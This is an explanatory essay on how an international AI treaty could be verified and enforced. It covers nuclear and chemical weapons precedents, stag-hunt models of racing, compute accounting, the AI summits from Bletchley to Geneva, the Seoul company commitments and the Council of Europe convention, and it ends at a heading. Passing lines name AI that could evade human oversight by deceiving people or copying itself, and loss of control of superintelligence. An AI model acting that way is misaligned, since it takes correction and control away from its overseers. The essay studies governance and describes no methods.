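# Designing verification and enforcement bodies for an international AI treaty

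## What a treaty body does and why an AI agreement would need one

A treaty body is the set of organs that states create or appoint to run a treaty. It usually has an assembly of all the member states, a smaller council that meets more often, and a secretariat, which is the permanent staff and includes any inspectors. Much of its work is verification, which means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping its obligations. Some bodies also take part in enforcement, which means imposing consequences on a party that breaks its obligations. No international body inspects the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) today. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for institutions, from scientific panels that would only assess evidence to agencies that would enforce restrictions.

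Designers of an AI treaty body can draw on three much-studied precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare each state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium with what they find on site, a system called safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its staff verified the destruction of declared stockpiles, and they inspect chemical plants. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits states to phase out chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. The parties report their own figures, and a committee of parties takes up the cases of those that fall behind, but the protocol has no standing inspectorate.

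### How a state becomes bound

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. A treaty binds only states that consent to it, and for important treaties consent usually takes two steps. An authorised official signs the treaty, and the state later ratifies it, which is the formal act of consent. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*.

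Most treaties enter into force only when a condition is met, often a fixed number of ratifications, and some require that particular kinds of state be among those ratifying. This requirement matters for AI because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so one that entered into force without the states hosting most of the world's AI hardware would restrain very little.

Companies build most advanced AI, and the Vienna Convention covers only agreements between states. An AI treaty of this kind would therefore reach companies through the laws of the states where they operate. Under the Convention, a party could not excuse a breach by pointing to a gap in those laws.

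A declaration or pledge may use the same words as a treaty and create no legal duty at all. The title does not settle the matter. The 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is a statement of aspirations; what counts is whether the parties intended to bind themselves. The declarations and company promises from the AI summits held since 2023 are voluntary commitments. (Confusingly, arms control uses "declaration" for something else: a party's formal statement of the materials, sites or activities that a treaty covers. That is the sense from here on.)

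### Obligation, precision and delegation

Binding force is only one way in which agreements differ. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three measures, each a matter of degree. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they hand to third parties to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The three vary independently, as their examples show:

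| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | High | High | Low |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975), on European security | Low | Moderate to high | Low |

The ozone entries are two stages of one regime. The 1985 agreement was a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and to which states later add protocols with specific duties. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

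States delegate authority to a treaty body, and how much they need to delegate depends partly on how the agreement's rules are worded. Abbott and colleagues point out that when no court or agency has authority to interpret a vague rule, the states under it interpret it for themselves. An AI treaty that only told its parties to "develop advanced models safely" would leave each government to judge its own compliance. Negotiators could instead write a precise numerical limit, which needs less interpretation but may go out of date, or they could keep the general wording and give a body real power to apply it. The three scales describe the form of an agreement. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out whether states comply, and they do not claim that more legalisation is better.

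### Why each side fears restraining alone

The case for verification is that two states may both prefer mutual restraint but still race if either doubts that the other will hold back. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this assurance problem with Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters all prefer to catch a stag, but they can do so only if everyone stays at their post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter eats and the others go hungry. In the table below, a higher number is a better outcome for that state. The order of the numbers follows the stag hunt, but their sizes are illustrative.

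| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 0, B: 3 |
| **State A races** | A: 3, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does best by restraining if it is sure that B will too, but A is never sure. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. The same calculation applies to B, so either government will race if it thinks the other is only 60% likely to restrain, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

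Suppose a monitoring system catches a secret advance three times out of four, early enough for the other side to resume its own programme, and that a timely response returns both states to the ordinary race, worth 2 to each. For A, the average value of restraining while B cheats rises from 0 to 1.5, and the value of cheating while B restrains falls from 3 to 2.25. Because detection reduces both the harm from misplaced trust and the reward for cheating, restraint becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds about 22%, even though B is no more trustworthy than before.

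Jervis argued that inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning, but that even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the other state will not turn aggressive later, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

The harder cases begin when B would rather win than have both sides hold back. Suppose B values a successful secret breakout at 5 and mutual restraint at 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which B wants to cheat even if it fully trusts A. Detection can still deter B if the chance of catching it in time exceeds one third. If B values the breakout at 12, the chance must exceed 80%. If B expects to win an open race, and so prefers even that to mutual restraint, no rate of detection is high enough, because detection can at worst bring about the open race.

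Which case describes AI is disputed, in large part because modellers make different assumptions about what states want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each state a security payoff of *m*<sub>A</sub> − *ψm*<sub>B</sub>, its own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by a positive factor *ψ*. If safety work slows capability, a state that pauses alone loses ground, so every state cuts safety to the minimum. This result follows from the formula, which has no term for a catastrophe that hits both sides. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue instead that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger even the state that built it first, through war with rivals, loss of control of the system, or an extreme concentration of power at home. Rational states would then race only if they expected others to, as in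 the stag hunt. This argument is conditional because it adopts, without defending, the assumptions of those who favour a race, including that governments are rational and well informed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares both considerations. A would-be defector weighs its better odds of winning against the added risk of catastrophe, and quick detection reduces that advantage because the other side can drop the agreement at once.

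*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while each keeps an incentive to advance in secret. The weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Hardware keeps accumulating during the pause, doubling every six months in the model, so by month 24 the catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months. That time sets the window for responding to a secret advance. In the worked example, the agreement needs a window of at least 6.89 months and stops being supportable at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unsupportable from the start. These are scenario numbers from a single-author working paper, and the dates are too uncertain to plan around. The mechanism is more believable: a pause on development that lets hardware accumulate gets harder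 to police every month. By the same logic, the response window would shrink more slowly under a treaty that also limited hardware.

### What there is to count

AI chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Operators install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections. A training run is the continuous computation that produces or substantially improves a model, and inference is running the finished model for users. Compute is the work the chips do in either case, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

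If 20,000 chips can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieve 40% of that over a 90-day run, they perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total.

Proposals count compute because the other inputs to AI are so hard to count. Software and data can be copied at almost no cost and fit on a drive, while chips are physical objects that draw power and that few firms can make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares compute, data, algorithms and talent on four properties that make an input governable, and rates compute high on all four. For concentration of supply, one of the four, it rates algorithms and talent medium and data low. A significant fraction of the compute behind the most advanced models was also in a relatively small number of data centres. These findings date from early 2024, and the paper warns that the supply chain could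 change.

Compute is still a proxy for risk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verified count of operations does not show whether a model is dangerous; somebody has to show separately that the limit addresses the risk. Counting hardware also misses the spread of ideas. The calibration that Gan uses implies that the weaker country initially draws 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, though nobody has measured this share. And the chips that train a model can also serve customers, with the building that houses them looking much the same either way. This casts some doubt on Katzke and Futerman's claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

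### One breach, from declaration to response

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without the treaty body's approval, and State B decides to cheat with the 20,000 chips mentioned above.

The process starts when B declares the data centre, the number of chips and their use, which B says is inference for paying customers. The declaration is false, but it is useful because it gives everyone else a claim to test. Baker and colleagues divide the testing into two jobs, checking that declared uses are accurate and checking for undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres.

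Monitoring comes next. On day 20 of the run, the secretariat notices that power meters at the site show the chips working near their limit day and night, although customer traffic should fall after midnight. The mismatch doesn't prove a breach, since B may have a faulty meter or a customer in another time zone, so the secretariat asks for an explanation. It finds the answer unconvincing and sends inspectors, who count chips, compare records with the declared use and interview staff. B will want to protect trade secrets unrelated to the treaty, so the rules have to allow some shielding. If B refuses entry altogether, the treaty can treat the refusal itself as a breach, and Baker and colleagues note that the other parties could also presume that B has something to hide.

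The inspectors report what they saw. Somebody must then judge formally whether B has broken its obligations. In most designs, a political organ such as the council makes this finding. The response comes only after the finding. The council might order B to stop, suspend its rights under the treaty or recommend sanctions. The other parties might suspend their own obligations, under rules in the law of treaties, and resume training.

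Suppose the inspection takes 30 days to arrange and complete, and the council debates for 60. The finding arrives on day 110, but B's run ended on day 90, so B already has the model. Every step worked, but the treaty still failed, because State A's reassurance depends on how quickly an effective response follows the first sign of cheating, and good sensors don't help if the council is slow. If B had used an undeclared data centre, there would have been no meter to read, and detection would have depended on intelligence services, satellite images or a whistleblower.

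### Agreements that work without inspectors

Some arms control agreements have done without a treaty body. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, is binding and precise but set up no inspecting body. Each side watched the other with its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. Abbott and colleagues classify the US–Soviet arms control treaties as a group in the same way, as high in obligation and precision but low in delegation. A sceptic can fairly say that an international secretariat adds mostly delay when two rivals care enough to watch each other.

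The 1963 treaty worked on these terms partly because it banned only tests that the parties could detect for themselves. An explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators left them out of the ban because they could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow.

Much less of AI is visible from outside. Satellites can spot a very large data centre under construction but cannot show which model is trained there. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among six possible layers of verification, alongside security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and staff interviews and whistleblowing. Intelligence gathering has precedents, and a state may be able to do it alone, but they call its effectiveness unclear, and the results are hard for third parties to check.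 The technical layers could reveal more, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

An agreement with many parties also needs an inspectorate more than one with two. If State A has a source inside State B's programme and they are the only parties, A can act on what it knows. If there are forty parties and A wants them all to impose sanctions, it must either expose the source or ask the others to take its word. An inspectorate that answers to all forty would spare A that choice.

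## What AI summits and company pledges have committed anyone to

Governments have held four international summits on AI since 2023, and a fifth will follow in Geneva in June 2027. The declarations they have signed at these meetings are not legally binding. The most specific promises came from companies, which agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish the level of risk they would not accept and to hold back any model that exceeded it. But each company sets its own level, and the promises give no outside body the power to check compliance. The summits run alongside a scientific panel at the United Nations and talks between the United States and China.

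### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to its declaration, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, from the most capable models. Getting the United States and China to acknowledge this risk jointly was probably the summit's main diplomatic achievement.

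The governments promised much less than they acknowledged. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or beyond the level of today's best. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in each country, and they recognised that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". A signatory could therefore do very little and still comply. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

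A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, together with leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The participants recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on testing.

The meeting produced a commission for an international scientific report on AI safety, and the British and American governments each used the occasion to set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Both institutes have continued since the prime minister and president who launched them left office.

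### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Leaders from ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, the same group that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. China, Brazil and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration, but none of them appears on either list of signatories in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

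The ministers were unusually specific about which risks would be severe. They named a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, such as by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless reduced.

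*New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release, slightly overstated the agreement when it described countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers signed a plan to collaborate, "with the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the next summit, in France. The statement from that summit contained no thresholds. No country had broken an obligation, because none had accepted one, and nobody had the job of asking where the proposals were. A shared threshold would have been the first result of the summit series that a treaty body could check.

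Two other Seoul documents lasted longer. One was a Statement of Intent annexed to the leaders' declaration, in which the leaders said they aimed to link their safety institutes in an international network. The other was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed.

### Paris, New Delhi and the plans for Geneva

France and India chaired the third summit, now called the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was far larger than the earlier ones, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The final statement covered accessible and trustworthy AI, jobs, market concentration and the environment. In the version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the signatories say they have "identified priorities and launched concrete actions" to serve the public interest and narrow digital divides. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that 58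 countries, the EU and the African Union signed, while the organisation Climate Action reported 61 countries and the same two bodies.

China signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that it did not go far enough in defining global governance or dealing with national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech to warn against "excessive regulation" of AI. A stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it is hard to imagine one that would have satisfied both countries.

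The lasting results were mostly funding and partnerships. The French government announced a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a foundation that supports public datasets and open-source tools. France and two UN agencies also launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI.

All of this concerned civilian AI. The Paris statement, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), opens with a note limiting it to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Military AI has a separate series, the Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which first met in The Hague in February 2023. Representatives of about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding "call to action" there, though some outsiders asked governments to start negotiating binding law instead. The series met again in Seoul in September 2024 and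 in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and Kenya is due to host the fourth meeting in April 2027. The split matters for verification because the same data centre can train a model for a hospital or for an air force, and an inspector limited to civil uses would have to rely on the host to say which it was.

New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Delegations came from more than 100 countries and included over 20 heads of state and about 60 ministers. Only one of the seven working groups that prepared the summit focused on safe and trusted AI; the others covered subjects such as economic growth, skills and access to computing resources. India set a Guinness World Record by collecting 250,946 pledges from the public in 24 hours for a campaign on responsible AI. According to TechPolicy.Press, the American delegation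 arrived with an agenda of "domination" and spoke of AI as a race against China.

The Swiss president offered Geneva as the next venue at the Delhi meeting. The United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will steer the preparations. Public consultations and smaller events will precede the summit.

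Switzerland's responsible minister, Albert Rosti, at least wants to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", in the words of the Indian broadcaster NDTV. So far, though, Switzerland has only made arrangements for a conference. One government department leads the work, and *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about six million francs. Each summit host has chosen its own title and priorities, and there is no secretariat to carry unfinished tasks from one host to the next. That may be part of why the Seoul thresholds disappeared.

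### The safety report and the institute network

The International AI Safety Report is one of two products of the early summits that have continued through every change of theme. In it, an international group of experts reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

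The leaders at Seoul said they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies "where appropriate". The report gives negotiators a common account of the science, which they would need before agreeing on what a treaty should limit. But its experts do not judge whether any government or company has kept its promises. Political support has also weakened. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that the United States had withheld its backing from the new edition.

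The network of AI safety institutes has also survived. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU backed the Seoul Statement of Intent, and Kenya has since agreed to take part in the network. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and the British institute became its coordinator. The two founding institutes had already dropped the word from their own names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In October 2026 the American institute changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

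The network's work is technical. In July 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), focusing on leaks of sensitive information and on cybersecurity. This work matters for a treaty because laboratories need common methods before their tests can support a finding of breach. If two laboratories test the same model and get different results, a finding based on either is unlikely to persuade anyone.

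The member institutes vary in size. Japan's has about 23 staff. Canada gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025, with a budget of 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years.

Membership in the network gives no member the right to enter a company, demand a model or order anyone to stop. The EU's AI Office can require documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but those powers come from the EU's own AI Act and cover models on the European market. The American member's mandate could also complicate building an inspectorate on the network. The US Department of Commerce gave its centre the job of representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. A body with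 that job can share test methods with its partners, but it might not help them inspect an American company.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 included most of the best-known Western developers, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The table follows the eight numbered clauses in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

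| Clause | What the company promises | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | How much weight to give outside evaluators |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to monitor how close its models come | Where the thresholds lie, with input from governments "as appropriate" |
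| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Which measures to use |
| IV | To follow a set process when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all of this | How much to invest |
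| VI | To assign internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | What counts as sufficient |
| VII | To publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and to share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence | Whether any outsiders take part |

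The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. This was the only commitment with a deadline and the easiest for an outsider to check.

Clauses II and IV matter most. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and its own tests then suggest a new model can do this. The company must look for ways to reduce the risk, for example by training the model to refuse such requests and by securing the weights. If these measures bring the risk back under the threshold, it may release the model. If nothing it tries works, it has promised to stop altogether, which is a stronger commitment than any government has made at a summit.

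However, the same company runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether the remedy worked. It could also have set a higher threshold at the start. It can make changes later too, because the signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they publicly explain why. The commitments are explicitly voluntary and carry no penalty for a breach.

In clause II, the companies agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. This could matter to treaty designers because the companies have already accepted that their own limits should match any common limit those governments might agree on.

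### Whether companies kept their word

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reports that twelve of the twenty companies that had promised to publish a framework had done so by December 2025. METR counted a framework as a published protocol for evaluating a company's models for severe risks and mitigating those risks. The twenty were the original sixteen companies plus Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025) reported the arrival of these four on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline.

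That is 60%, barely more than in March 2025, just after the deadline. An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that eleven companies had published by then, one of them (xAI) only a draft. Nvidia was the only addition in the next nine months.

| Signatories | Published by March 2025 | Published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Four that joined later | 1 | 2 |
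| All 20 | 11 | 12 |

Most of the companies that published a safety framework did so by the deadline, and missing it did little to make the others publish. The original signatories missing from METR's December list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a safety framework. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve companies on the list. Some of the missing companies may have published since, and not all of them build frontier models, to which the commitments apply. Still, two in five of the original signatories had not met the easiest clause ten months after the deadline.

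A published framework is also weak evidence that a company follows it. To check clause IV, an outsider would need the company's internal test results and a record of what managers decided after reading them. Companies hold both, and clause VII lets them withhold commercially sensitive information unless the public benefit of disclosure is great enough. The pledge has no inspector, and an inspector under a treaty would face the same difficulty in checking a false declaration.

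The Bletchley discussions on testing had a similar outcome. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted that summit, had insisted that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". In April 2024, *Politico* reported that many of them had not given governments access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common evaluation rules. That may have been a fair point, but neither side had a duty to settle anything by a particular date.

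### New promises in 2026

Anthropic pledged in its safety framework to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

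This is the stag hunt again, with companies as the hunters, and it is reasonable for a firm to make its restraint depend on what others do. But if every leading developer adopted Anthropic's condition, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The condition is also hard to reconcile with clause IV of the Seoul commitments, which makes no exception for competition. Anthropic could answer that the signatories had allowed for their approaches to evolve, but then each company could abandon the document's strongest clause whenever it wanted.

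In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first proposal without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had posted "Dario is right", which expressed agreement but made no commitment.

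Like resident inspectors, embedded evaluators could see things that no published framework reveals, such as a worrying test result on the day it comes in. But inspectors under a treaty report to the other parties and enter under rules that the host has accepted in law, whereas these evaluators would be there at the company's invitation. A rival or a foreign government would want to know whether the evaluators could publish a bad finding against the company's wishes, and whether the company could then remove them.

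On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The Associated Press headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it, as NDTV Profit noted.

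The accord improves on Seoul in one respect, since it calls for an auditor, while Seoul's clause VIII allows a company to answer that no outsiders are involved. How much this helps depends on who picks the auditor and what the company lets the auditor see. All six signatories are American. The accord may reassure people in the United States, but it gives a government in Beijing or Paris nothing it could verify for itself.

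### How firm the texts are

Abbott and colleagues designed their scales of obligation, precision and delegation for rules between states, but the scales also work well enough for company pledges. The main texts rate roughly as follows.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Main reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Low | Low | Low | Governments resolve to cooperate and act "as appropriate" |
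| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent (2024) | Low | Low | Low | Shared intentions on research and a network without powers |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Low | Low to moderate | Low | Names dangerous capabilities but sets no thresholds |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Low | Moderate | Low | Eight clauses and one deadline, with each company judging itself |
| Paris statement (2025) | Low | Low | Low | General priorities |
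| White House accord (2026) | Low | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Provides for an external auditor and an overseer, without legal force |

Every entry in the obligation column is the same. Precision is highest where companies wrote about their own conduct, and delegation rises slightly only with the 2026 accord. A text without legal force can still be exact about what its signatories should do, as the Helsinki Final Act showed. The governments at the AI summits could have agreed on a numerical threshold or a reporting format without signing a treaty, but so far they have not.

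### Drift or breadth

Critics of the summit series argue that it began as a response to danger and turned into promotion. The name changed from Safety Summit in 2023 to Action Summit in 2025 and Impact Summit in 2026, which the law firm Crowell & Moring read as a shift away from safety and governance towards practical results. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* called Paris an "AI festival", with corporate side events and a late-night dance party, and contrasted it with the sober mood at Bletchley. Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity". According to an analysis in TechPolicy.Press, France and India both treated their summits mainly as trade events.

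The defence is that a narrow safety agenda had little to offer most of the world. Governments that host no frontier developer have reasons to care about access, jobs and investment, and would not keep coming to meetings that ignored these. Attendance supports this, rising from 29 governments at Bletchley to more than 100 countries in Paris and again in New Delhi. China, which had signed nothing at Seoul, signed in Paris. A treaty that needed wide membership, for instance to stop developers from moving their data centres to a country outside it, would have to include the countries that a broader agenda attracts.

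The critics are right that the agenda moved away from safety, and the dropped risk thresholds are their best evidence. But the early summits did not bind anyone either. Bletchley was entirely about safety, and the governments there promised nothing that a verifier could test. It is also unclear how much harm the change of theme did. Vance objected to regulation, and a Paris text full of risk thresholds would have given him more to object to, so the United States might well have refused to sign even if the summit had kept to safety.

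Counting signatories treats all signatures alike, even though some matter more than others. Nine of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments have their headquarters in the United States. For a treaty on frontier models, the support of sixty governments without the United States would matter less than that of a handful including both the United States and China. Neither the Seoul texts nor the Paris statement had both countries' support. The United States joined only the former, and China only the latter.

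## Treaty law and official talks on AI outside the summits

Governments have also dealt with AI outside the summits, but so far none of these efforts gives international inspectors access to data centres. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is not yet in force because only the EU has ratified it. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a recurring meeting on AI, and China has proposed a world AI organisation. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents.

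### The Council of Europe convention

The convention deals mostly with AI systems that people already use. In the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party promises to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, it must offer an effective remedy to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Article 16, which comes closest to safety regulation, requires governments to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems, including, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it decides this for itself.

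A government could meet these duties by doing a great deal or very little. Under the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), parties may rely on existing laws and even on non-binding guidance. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the convention would rate high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, like the 1985 ozone convention, another framework convention.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government must address the risks either by applying the convention's main chapters or by taking "other appropriate measures". It files its choice with the Council when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three choices so far. Norway will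 apply the main chapters to companies, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls this a "get-out clause" for the private sector. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, says the convention's flexible principles make it more robust, but expects exemptions for most private activity to limit its effect. "Exemption" is a little strong, since even Ukraine has promised to do something. Still, a government could satisfy the clause by giving industry some advice, and no international body could overrule it.

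The other exclusions matter more for a treaty on frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they are expected to respect international law in those activities. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. The secret 90-day training run in the earlier example would probably fall outside the convention even if State B were a party, because nobody had released the model.

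### One ratification out of five

The convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May 2026 during a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed a month later. The Dutch database still showed 21 signatures and one ratification in late October.

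The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. China is not among them and cannot sign, because only the Council's members, the EU and the states that took part in the negotiations can sign the convention. Once the treaty is in force, the Council could invite China to join, but only if every party agreed.

Even after a fifth ratification, the convention would start operating slowly. It would enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, that date would be 1 May. The parties would have until May 2028 to agree on rules of procedure, and the founding parties would have until May 2029 to submit their first reports.

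Few governments have ratified the convention, and *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, presents an explanation from Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer. He calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a binding treaty in form but for now mainly lets governments signal their support. Signing improves a government's reputation and takes little effort, while ratifying takes more work at home. Governments may also worry that the parties' joint interpretations would gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, especially if competitors stay out. The EU had an easier path because it had already passed the AI Act. This explanation is plausible, but slow ratification alone is not enough to tell whether governments are wary of the treaty or just busy.

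In November 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Among many other things, the resolution called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to cover technologies with consequences for global security. It does not start negotiations.

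### What would happen to a party in breach

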